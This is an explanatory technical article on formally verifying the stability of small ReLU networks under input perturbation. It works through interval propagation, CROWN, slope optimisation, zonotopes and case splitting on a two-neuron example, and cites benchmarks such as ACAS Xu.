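# Formally verifying that a small neural network's output stays stable when its input is perturbed

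## What a stability certificate claims

Formally verifying a neural network means proving, usually with the help of a program, that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Much of the research concerns stability, the property that a small change to the input leaves the output unchanged. Trained networks often lack this property, so two images that look identical to a person can receive different labels. Such pairs are easy to find because gradient descent, which is used to train networks, can also search for them. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, though a noisy sensor can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

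Testing can expose failures of this kind but cannot rule them out, because even a small neighbourhood of an input contains far more points than anyone can test. A stability certificate is a proof that covers the whole neighbourhood. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods for neural networks allows both a closed question (does the output vary by less than this threshold over this domain?) and an open one (what is the largest domain over which it is stable?). A certificate answers the closed question, and a series of certificates at different distances narrows down the answer to the open one.

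### The network, the ball and the margin

A feed-forward ReLU network turns an input vector into an output vector in layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Each hidden layer then applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry z of the result, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with 0. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its outputs can take either sign. Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is a fixed, deterministic function f, and one can prove theorems about it as about any other function. A classifier has one output, or score, per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

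"Small change" needs a reference input, here a, and a distance from it. The two usual choices give these sets, for a perturbation radius ε:

ℓ∞ ball: all x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

ℓ2 ball: all x with √(Σ (xᵢ − aᵢ)²) ≤ ε

With two inputs, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a square of side 2ε, and the ℓ2 ball of the same radius is the disc inside it, so a proof for the square also covers the disc. An ℓ2 certificate at radius ε covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only ε/√n, where n is the number of inputs, because the corners of an ℓ∞ ball are √n times as far from its center as its faces are. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that radius is ε/28. A certified radius is therefore hard to interpret unless the norm is also given. Many applications use a box with a different width in each coordinate, which makes sense when one input is a distance in feet and another is an angle.

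Let c be the class that the network predicts at a. For each rival class j, the margin is the score of c minus the score of j:

mⱼ(x) = f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)

A stability certificate proves that mⱼ(x) > 0 for every rival j and every x in the ball. The true radius is the distance from a to the nearest input where mⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for some j. A method's certified radius is the largest ε for which it can prove the property. It never exceeds the true radius, but it can be much smaller.

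Some networks return a quantity instead of a class. The property is then that the output stays within a stated interval, l ≤ f(x) ≤ u, for every x in the ball. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a report on an annual contest between verification programs, includes a case from Collins Aerospace. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component, and the estimate must stay in an expected range as long as the inputs stay within their own ranges. The same methods apply to this kind of property, with f(x) − l and u − f(x) serving as the margins, except that they may equal 0.

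### A network with two hidden neurons

The following network is small enough to check with pencil and paper:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

m = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 1.5

One can read the network as a two-class classifier with scores ReLU(z1) + 1.5 and ReLU(z2), so m is the margin of the first class over the second. At the reference input (1, 0), both hidden neurons receive the value 1, so m = 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. How far can the input move, in the ℓ∞ norm, before m reaches 0?

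Testing a few points gives a rough idea of the radius. At (1, −1) the neurons receive 0 and 2, so m = −0.5 and the prediction has changed. That point lies at distance 1, so the true radius is less than 1. At ε = 0.5 the four corners of the square give m = 0.5 twice and m = 2.5 twice. These positive values suggest that the prediction is stable across the square but don't prove it, because a function with kinks can dip lower between the corners. A proof must cover every point of the square, and different proof methods do not all give the same radius.

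### How small is small

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers benchmark networks ranging from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. SafeNLP, with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 parameters and 5 inputs, are widely used benchmarks near the lower end and give a fair sense of what "small" means.

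The two safeNLP networks classify sentences. A language model first turns a sentence into a vector, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons sorts the vector into one of two classes. One network deals with chatbots that must disclose that they are machines, the other with medical chatbots and harmful advice. To build each property, the benchmark's designers reworded a sentence in many ways that keep its meaning, then drew a box around the vectors of all the rewordings. A proof of the property shows that the network gives every point in the box the same class, but it does not cover the language model.

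ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid a collision. It belongs to ACAS X, a newer family of systems than the TCAS that large commercial aircraft must carry. Its designers computed a score for every possible advisory beforehand and stored the scores in a table of more than 2 GB, too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how they trained small networks, about 3 MB in total, to approximate the table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that there are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in all. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading,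 and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the margin here is the rival's score minus that of the chosen advisory.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced these networks to verification research and described them as an early prototype. Their long use as a benchmark does not show that aircraft fly with them. Engineers have other ways to shrink the tables, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes one that uses no neural network.

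### Proved, counterexample, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the property holds for every input in the set. "Counterexample" comes with a specific input for which the property fails. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time, or its bounds on the output were too loose to determine whether the property holds.

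*Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a MathWorks exercise, covers all three. The other aircraft is 15,000 feet away, directly to the left, and the network advises a weak right turn. The exercise fixes the geometry and varies the speeds of both aircraft. When the speeds vary by up to 3 per cent either way, the verifier proves that the advice stays the same. At 8 per cent, a bounding method called CROWN returns "unproven", but a refinement of it, α-CROWN, proves the property for the same inputs, so the first result was due to a limitation of CROWN. At 25 per cent, neither method can prove the property because it is false. A search finds speeds at which the network switches to "clear of conflict".

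Most tools read the network from a file in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models, and the property from a file in VNN-LIB, a query language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines that language formally. In the competition, a query describes a counterexample. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.5, it would describe an input with x1 between 0.5 and 1.5, x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, and m at most 0. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the property holds, so many tools print "unsat" (for unsatisfiable) to report that a property is proved.

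A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. The two properties are independent. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A complete verifier may still answer "unknown" in practice if it reaches a time limit, such as the 116 seconds that the 2025 competition allowed for each ACAS Xu property.

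Of the two, soundness matters more to anyone who relies on the result. A reported counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but there is usually no such quick test for a reported proof. The competition's scoring reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Rounding errors can also undermine a proof even when the algorithm is right.

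### Failed searches and probable guarantees

Before they attempt a proof, many verifiers search for a counterexample by following the gradient of the margin downhill from random starting points. Finding a counterexample disproves stability, but failing to find one does not prove it. In the MathWorks exercise at 25 per cent, the first 49 attempts found nothing and the 50th found a counterexample. Some tools nevertheless rely on sampling to declare that a property holds. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the inputs, refines the extremes that it finds and answers "unsat" when those extremes satisfy the property. Its developer correctly describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the sampled range cannot be wider than the output's true range, whereas a proof needs bounds that are at least as wide.

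Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee with a stated probability. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, whose prediction is the class that the network gives most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input. Computing those frequencies exactly is out of reach, so the method evaluates many noisy copies and derives confidence bounds from them: p, a lower bound on the frequency of the leading class, and q, an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified radius as

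r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the prediction is stable within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.64.

The method works with almost any architecture, which makes it attractive for large models. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It also depends on random samples, so it can be false. At a confidence level of 99.9 per cent, the procedure may return too large a radius in up to one run in a thousand. There is less reason to accept these limitations for networks the size of ACAS Xu, where a deterministic proof is often feasible.

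### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one ball around one reference input. ISO/IEC warn that such local guarantees do not extend to other samples, and the stable radius can vary considerably between inputs. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, their verifier proved the advisory stable up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the largest they tried. At the other two, it found counterexamples at 0.05 and could prove stability only at 0.025. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched for the critical radius of many images under each of 12 classifiers of handwritten digits. For 11 of the 12, the radii fitted a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. They argue that the usual summary, the share of inputs that pass at one preset ε, hides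 this spread, because two networks can have the same share even if the passing inputs have critical radii far above ε in one and barely above it in the other.

A stability property can also be global, meaning that any two inputs within a given distance of each other produce similar outputs. Katz and colleagues encoded this with two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region. They could prove it only for small networks.

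A certificate does not cover changes outside the ball, including some that look slight to a person. Turning a photograph by a few degrees alters many pixels by a large amount, and Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates in the usual norms are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. A stable network also does not guarantee that the system around it is safe. Certificates for all 45 ACAS Xu networks would not show that two aircraft never collide, because that depends on how both move between advisories. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* addresses this harder problem by analysing the networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

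A certificate also does not show whether the prediction is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an unlimited true radius everywhere but is worthless. More generally, every input with a positive margin has a true radius above zero, even when the prediction is wrong. Katz and colleagues found an input on which an ACAS Xu network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. The mistaken advice could receive a valid certificate for a small enough ball around that input.

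Cullen and colleagues conclude from this that a user cannot tell from a certificate whether an attack has taken place, because an input that an attacker has already altered can carry one too. An attacker who can see certified radii can also tell which inputs are not worth attacking. They suspect that certified guarantees may amount to "more security theater than actual security". *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification, arguing that stability against small ℓp changes is a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and that a proof ends the race between new attacks and new defences. Both can be right, since stability can be necessary for security and still be far from sufficient. For a small controller that reads noisy sensors, the objection about attackers matters less than whether ε is as large as the noise.

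Finally, a change of output is not always an error. In the MathWorks exercise, the counterexample at 25 per cent involves a much slower intruder, which may pose no threat, so "clear of conflict" could be the correct advice. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, tried to measure how often this happens with images. They collected counterexamples from a leading verifier and used a panel of other classifiers, in place of a human expert, to judge whether the new label was a defensible reading of the altered image. The panel accepted the new label in 48 of 695 cases (6.9 per cent) for a small digit classifier at ε = 0.03, and in 12 of 615 (just under 2 per cent) for a classifier of small colour photographs. When the researchers inspected the images themselves, they found more of the new labels defensible. Their counts come to 79 of 695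 for the digits, about 11 per cent (the paper prints 12.86), and 35 of 615 for the photographs, nearly 6 per cent. Many handwritten digits resemble more than one numeral. The researchers then changed the property so that a label counted as a failure only if the panel had not accepted it for the original image. By their own inspection, the share of digit counterexamples with a defensible new label fell to about 3 per cent.

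## Bounding the output by interval and linear relaxation

A verifier can prove that a margin stays positive on a ball by finding any positive lower bound on the margin there, even if it cannot find the exact minimum. Relaxation methods compute such a bound by replacing each operation in the network with a relaxation, a simpler set or pair of functions that encloses the operation's true behaviour. These methods are sound because the enclosure contains every value that the network can produce on the ball. It usually contains other values too, so the bound can be negative even when the prediction is stable, and the verifier must then return "unknown". How often the verifier fails in this way depends on how much of the network's structure the enclosure keeps.

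### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest enclosure gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit. Interval bound propagation starts from the limits on the inputs, aᵢ − ε and aᵢ + ε, and computes new limits one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the rule for an affine layer in terms of the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each interval. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b, then

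μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The midpoint passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The half-widths add up, because in the worst case every incoming value sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the result in the same direction. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases, so if its input lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The same reasoning covers tanh, the sigmoid and any other increasing activation function.

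For the two-neuron network at the reference input (1, 0), the calculation has three steps:

1. The inputs have midpoints 1 and 0 and half-width ε. Both hidden neurons add or subtract the two inputs, so z1 and z2 each have midpoint 1 and half-width 2ε.
2. As long as ε is at most 0.5, the lower limit 1 − 2ε is not negative, and ReLU leaves both intervals unchanged.
3. The margin m = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 1.5 has midpoint 1.5 and half-width 2ε + 2ε, so m ≥ 1.5 − 4ε.

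This bound is positive for every ε below 0.375, so the certified radius is 0.375.

ReLU plays no part in the looseness of this result. At ε = 0.4 both neurons still receive only positive inputs, so on the whole square the network is just the linear function m = 2·x2 + 1.5, whose minimum is 0.7. The interval bound is −0.1. The loss occurs in the last step, which pairs the lowest z1 with the highest z2. The lowest z1 requires x1 = 0.6, while the highest z2 requires x1 = 1.4, and no input satisfies both. Once the method has stored z1 and z2 as separate intervals, it has no record that they share x1. Geometrically, the possible pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond, and the two intervals describe the square around it, which has twice the area. In a deeper network each layer adds an error of this kind to the intervals that it receives, and Gowal and colleagues note that the bounds are often loose for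 arbitrary networks. (Training can adapt a network to them, as a later section explains.)

A verifier can often tighten its bound on the margin between two classes, without extra computation, by folding the subtraction of their scores into the last affine layer instead of bounding each score separately and subtracting the limits. If the two scores are 3h and 2h, where h is a hidden neuron with values between 1 and 2, separate limits give a margin of at least 3 − 4 = −1. Folding gives the margin h, which is at least 1. This doesn't tighten the bound for the two-neuron network, because its two scores depend on different hidden neurons.

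### Linear bounds and backward substitution

A verifier can bound each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons instead of by numbers, which lets a shared input cancel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, CROWN. DeepPoly, which comes from research on program analysis, uses the same relaxation for ReLU, and *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) treats the two methods as one.

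Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs need enclosing. Suppose that a ReLU neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is z. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. In the remaining case, l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: its input can be positive or negative within the ball, and no single line describes it. CROWN then encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s(z − l), where s = u/(u − l) and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

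The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the graph. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the graph.

The verifier now works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU output with its lower line if the output's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, so the expression cannot increase. It then replaces each z with its affine formula in terms of the previous layer, collects terms and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function w·x + c that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the ball.

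The closing step finds the minimum of that function. Over an ℓp ball of radius ε around a, the minimum is

w·a + c − ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖w‖q is called the dual norm. For an ℓ∞ ball, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, since every coordinate can move by the full ε at once. For an ℓ2 ball, it is the Euclidean length of w.

The lines require l and u for each hidden neuron. The verifier computes these by running the same procedure on each neuron as though it were an output, starting with the first layer. Because l and u depend on ε, and the lines depend on l and u, Zhang and colleagues find the certified radius by binary search. The two-neuron network is simple enough to solve by hand.

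For ε up to 0.5, both neurons are stable. Substitution cancels x1 and gives m = 2·x2 + 1.5, so the lower bound 1.5 − 2ε is exact. At ε = 0.5 this bound is still 0.5, so CROWN certifies the output beyond interval propagation's limit of ε = 0.375.

Above 0.5 both neurons are unstable, with l = 1 − 2ε and u = 1 + 2ε. Since u is larger than |l|, the rule gives α = 1. At ε = 0.6 the limits are −0.2 and 2.2, and the chord's slope is 2.2/2.4 = 11/12. The first ReLU appears in m with a plus sign and takes the lower line, and the second appears with a minus sign and takes the chord:

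m ≥ z1 − (11/12)(z2 + 0.2) + 1.5

= (x1 + x2) − (11/12)(x1 − x2) − 11/60 + 1.5

= (1/12)·x1 + (23/12)·x2 + 79/60

At (1, 0) this function equals 1.4. Its weights add up to 2, so it can fall by at most 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 within the square. The margin is therefore at least 0.2, which completes the certificate for ε = 0.6.

At ε = 0.7 the limits are −0.4 and 2.4, and the slope is 6/7. The same steps give

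m ≥ (1/7)·x1 + (13/7)·x2 + 1.157

which equals 1.3 at (1, 0) and can fall by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The bound is −0.1, so CROWN returns "unknown". The property nevertheless holds. The lowest margin in this square is 0.1, which the network reaches at (1, −0.7), for example. A tighter relaxation, described below, proves that it goes no lower.

For any ε above 0.5, the linear function equals 2 − ε at the reference input and its weights add up to 2, so the lower bound is 2 − 3ε. It reaches zero at ε = 2/3, the certified radius of CROWN with α = 1.

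The choice of norm affects the bounds on the neurons' inputs as well as the final step. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.7, z1 and z2 cannot fall below 1 − 0.7·√2, or about 0.01. Both inputs therefore stay positive, so no relaxation is needed and the method proves the exact bound of 0.1. The disc excludes the corners of the square, and a neuron's input becomes negative only near two of those corners.

### Optimising the slope

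Every α between 0 and 1 is sound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes to make the final bound as high as possible. Choosing α to minimise an area is a reasonable guess, but it does not optimise that bound directly. α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), does so by adjusting the slopes in gradient steps. The search can stop at any time and still leave a valid proof, since an imperfect slope makes the bound looser but never wrong.

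In the two-neuron network only the first neuron needs a lower line, so there is one slope to choose. For ε above 0.5 the lower bound on m is

α + 0.5 − 2ε if α ≤ s

1 − ε − α(2ε − 1) if α ≥ s

The first expression rises with α and the second falls, so the best choice is α = s, the slope of the chord. The lines bounding the two neurons are then parallel, and x1 cancels, as it does when both neurons are stable. The bound becomes 1 + 1/(4ε) − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = (1 + √3)/4, or about 0.683. With α = 0 the bound would be 0.5 − 2ε, no better than interval propagation at the same ε.

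| Lower bound on the margin | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.7 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.375 |
| CROWN, α = 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.667 |
| CROWN, best α | 0.7 | 0.217 | −0.043 | 0.683 |
| Lowest margin in the square | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |

The gain is small here because the network has only one slope to adjust. In a deep network, changing one slope alters the best value of many others. Better slopes can also narrow the limits l and u of later neurons, which brings their chords closer to the ReLU graph. This is how α-CROWN settled the case in the MathWorks exercise that CROWN had left unproven.

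### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to keep the linear dependence between neurons, and it works forwards. It writes every value as a fixed number plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The inputs of the two-neuron network become x1 = 1 + ε·e1 and x2 = ε·e2. It follows that

z1 = 1 + ε·e1 + ε·e2

z2 = 1 + ε·e1 − ε·e2

and in z1 − z2 the symbol e1 cancels. Affine layers keep this form exactly. An unstable ReLU needs a new noise symbol to represent the error of the relaxation, and the set can only keep its form if the lines above and below the ReLU have the same slope.

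*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) places zonotopes and CROWN in a single framework on this basis. In the verifiers DeepZ and Fast-Lin, the lower line is parallel to the chord, so α always equals s, whereas CROWN and DeepPoly can choose α separately for each neuron. For the two-neuron network, parallel lines are the best choice, and a zonotope certifies 0.683, slightly more than CROWN's rule does. On larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, choosing α for each neuron certified larger perturbations. For a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, a gain of 26 per cent. On a four-layer digit classifier of the same width, the gain was 21 per cent.

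### Smooth activation functions

Backward substitution works for any activation function that two lines can enclose. The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, curving upwards (convex) for negative inputs and downwards (concave) for positive ones. Zhang and colleagues use that shape to choose the lines:

- If the input is always positive, a tangent lies above the curve and the chord between the end points lies below it.
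- If the input is always negative, the chord lies above and a tangent lies below.
- If the input can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some positive input, and the lower line starts at the right end point and touches it at some negative input. A binary search finds the points of contact. If the point of contact would lie outside the interval, the chord takes that line's place.

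For tanh between 0.5 and 1.5, the tangent at the midpoint, 1, has the value 0.762 there and the chord has the value 0.684, so the two lines are less than 0.08 apart at that point. Halving the width of the interval cuts this gap to roughly a quarter for a smooth curve like tanh, but only to half for a ReLU when the interval is around its kink.

Many newer networks use activation functions that do not fit this pattern. GELU multiplies its input by the normal cumulative distribution function, Swish multiplies it by the sigmoid, and both dip below zero before they rise. Researchers can derive a relaxation for each function by hand. A verifier can also break the function into simpler operations and relax them one at a time, but this usually gives looser bounds.

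In June 2026, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, proposed a general construction called SLiR. It takes a line of any slope k and shifts it up just far enough to clear the function f:

offset = max over z in [l, u] of f(z) − kz

The line kz + offset is then an upper bound for any k, and taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a lower bound. For an unstable ReLU, the formula gives the chord when k = s and the line αz when k = α, so CROWN's relaxation is a special case. Since every slope gives a valid bound, gradient steps can optimise the slopes, as α-CROWN does.

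The maximum lies either at an end of the interval or at a point where the slope of f equals k. For the sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives those points exactly. For GELU and similar functions, SLiR encloses f between two piecewise linear functions, using a known limit on how steep f can be. It builds this enclosure once, before the optimisation begins, and then only has to check the ends of the linear pieces. To make the optimisation stable, SLiR confines each slope to the range of slopes on the convex hull of the graph, because a line whose slope is outside that range is always worse than one whose slope is inside it. It also expresses the slope through a sigmoid, so that a gradient step cannot move it out of the range.

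Kern and colleagues compared the methods on digit classifiers, using 100 images per network and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The table shows how many images each method certified after any optimisation of its relaxations. The example-guided method computes its relaxations in advance and does not optimise them. The last column shows how many images had no counterexample that a gradient search could find, which is the most that any sound method could certify.

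| Activation function | α-CROWN | Example-guided | SLiR | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish | 47 | 74 | 76 | 86 |
| Mish | 6 | 28 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 9 | 11 | 86 | 95 |

The paper's largest reported gain, up to 7.8 times as many verified properties, matches the LiSHT row, where SLiR certified 86 images and the better of the two tools it was compared with certified 11. That gain is not typical. For GELU, which has a hand-made relaxation in α-CROWN, SLiR certified five more images. On separate networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, the version of SLiR with exact offsets certified 33 and 21 images, against 33 and 20 for α-CROWN. On a colour-photograph classifier with LiSHT, none of these methods certified any images. SLiR mainly helps with functions that nobody has yet analysed by hand, where it also saves a lot of labour. It covers the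 activation functions that the two tools share in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

All these relaxations apply to functions of one variable. When a network multiplies two uncertain quantities, as a transformer does, the bounds are planes instead of lines. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) works out this extension.

### The convex relaxation barrier

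At ε = 0.7, no choice of α is enough to prove the two-neuron network stable. Using more lines per neuron might help. For an unstable ReLU with output y, the three conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ s(z − l) define a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph between l and u. Minimising the margin subject to the triangle of every neuron is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve to optimality.

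For this network the linear program returns −0.043, the same value as the best α, at the input (0.7, −0.7), where z1 = 0 and z2 = 1.4. The second ReLU outputs 1.4 there, but its triangle relaxation allows anything up to (6/7)(1.4 + 0.4), or about 1.543. The excess of 0.143 lowers the margin from its true value of 0.1 to −0.043, so the network appears to fail.

Salman and colleagues showed that this limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier, is general. Their framework covers interval propagation, zonotopes, CROWN, DeepPoly and several methods that solve the dual form of the optimisation problem. None of these methods can give a better bound than the tightest relaxation applied to each activation separately, which for ReLU is the triangle relaxation.

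To find out how much the barrier matters, they solved the full linear programs for a range of networks. One was an ordinarily trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. At ε = 0.02, attacks and an exact solver placed its robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies somewhere in the ball, between 10.16 and 13.48 per cent. The solver had a time limit, so it could not settle every image. Linear programming proved that the error is at most 26.41 per cent, while a fast linear method of the CROWN type proved a bound of only 35.11 per cent. Solving the relaxation to the optimum therefore closed less than half of the gap between the fast method's bound and the true robust error.

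They also measured radii for ten digit images and ten colour photographs. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the nearest counterexample that an attack found was at 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius that linear programming could certify. The true radius lies between the two, so the relaxation may account for only part of the gap. The ratio depended on how the network was trained, and was below 1.5 for networks trained with a relaxation of this kind.

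Salman and colleagues attribute the looseness to three sources. Each layer's relaxation uses separate limits for each neuron, so it ignores some of the correlation between neurons. Loose limits in early layers also make later limits looser. Finally, each unstable neuron adds its own error, which splitting the neuron into its two cases would remove. Methods that give tighter bounds than the barrier allows without splitting mostly address the first source.

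One approach is to relax several neurons together, as the verifier kPoly does. Let y1 and y2 be the two ReLU outputs of the running example. At ε = 0.7, z2 exceeds z1 by at most 1.4, and ReLU never increases a difference, so

y2 − y1 ≤ 1.4

This single joint constraint gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, the exact minimum. No constraint on only one neuron's input and output can express it. Other methods capture interactions within a layer using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that needs more computation. Salman and colleagues point out that the semidefinite relaxation is sometimes tighter than the triangle relaxation and sometimes looser.

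Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a way past the barrier that still relaxes one ReLU at a time. The triangle treats the ReLU as a function of the single number z, although z is itself a sum of several inputs with known limits. They relax the ReLU and the preceding sum as one function of those inputs. For the second neuron at ε = 0.7, their formula produces the inequality

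y2 ≤ x1 − (5/7)·x2 + 0.2

Its validity is easy to check. ReLU(x1 − x2) is a convex function, so a plane that is at least as high at all four corners of the square is at least as high everywhere inside it. At the corners the plane has the values 0, 1, 1.4 and 2.4, where the ReLU has 0, 1, 1 and 2.4. Combined with y1 ≥ x1 + x2, the inequality gives

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − x1 + (5/7)·x2 − 0.2 + 1.5 = (12/7)·x2 + 1.3

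and since x2 ≥ −0.7, the margin is at least 0.1. The relaxation that failed by 0.043 now succeeds with the exact value.

A neuron with two inputs has two such upper inequalities, but the worst-case number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, reaching about 3 × 10¹⁵ for 50 inputs, which is too many to list. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore add them as cutting planes. The verifier solves the relaxation, adds an inequality that the solution violates, and solves again. Their algorithm finds a violated inequality, or shows that there is none, in time proportional to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast version that uses backward substitution instead of a linear programming solver outperformed the full triangle linear program. It was also competitive with kPoly and certified more images in several cases.

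Exactness on two neurons does not carry over to networks in general. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extended the barrier for single neurons to a "universal convex barrier", so relaxing neurons jointly is not a general substitute for splitting. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how easy they are to verify. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* studied which continuous piecewise linear functions of one input can be represented by a ReLU network on which a given relaxation is exact. Such a network exists for every convex function of this kind under the DeepPoly and triangle relaxations, but only for some under the interval relaxation. Under multi-neuron relaxations, a single-layer network is enough for all of these functions, convex or not.

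### Running cost

Interval propagation multiplies one vector by W and another by |W| in each affine layer, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters, that is roughly 26,000 multiplications.

CROWN needs limits for every hidden layer, and each set requires its own pass back to the input. Zhang and colleagues give a running time of order m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. For ACAS Xu, which has 50 neurons per hidden layer, this is around six million multiplications, which take a fraction of a second. They report about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. Smooth activations added about 20 per cent to the time. Zonotope analysis has a running time of the same order in the worst case, because every unstable neuron adds a noise symbol to the calculations for all later layers.

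Each step of slope optimisation repeats the backward pass and its gradient computation. Kern and colleagues ran α-CROWN on a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 images and four processor cores. The initial bounds took 16 seconds in total and certified 27 images. With twenty gradient steps per bound, α-CROWN certified 33 but took 3,185 seconds, almost 200 times as long. SLiR with exact offsets also certified 33, in 4,966 seconds. Graphics processors shorten these times considerably because the work is mostly matrix products. *Fast and Complete* used them to compute many bounds in parallel inside a splitting method and reported speedups of up to five times over earlier complete verifiers.

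The full triangle relaxation requires the most computation of these methods. Its tightest form solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, and another for each rival class. An ACAS Xu query would need about 600, which grow larger with each layer. Salman and colleagues ran their linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

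## Exact answers by case splitting

A complete verifier can avoid the looseness of a relaxation by treating the two straight pieces of each ReLU as separate cases. Each combination of cases fixes every neuron as on (the output is z) or off (the output is 0). The network is linear on the inputs that produce this pattern, so linear programming finds the exact minimum of the margin there. The lowest of these minima is the exact minimum over the ball.

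The two-neuron network has four patterns. At ε = 0.7, where CROWN could not prove stability, they give these margins:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Margin m | Lowest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x2 + 1.5 | 0.1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 + 1.5 | 2.1 |
| off | on | 1.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.1 |
| off | off | 1.5 | no such input |

The two neurons cannot both be off, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and x1 is at least 0.3 in this square. The lowest margin is 0.1, so the prediction is stable.

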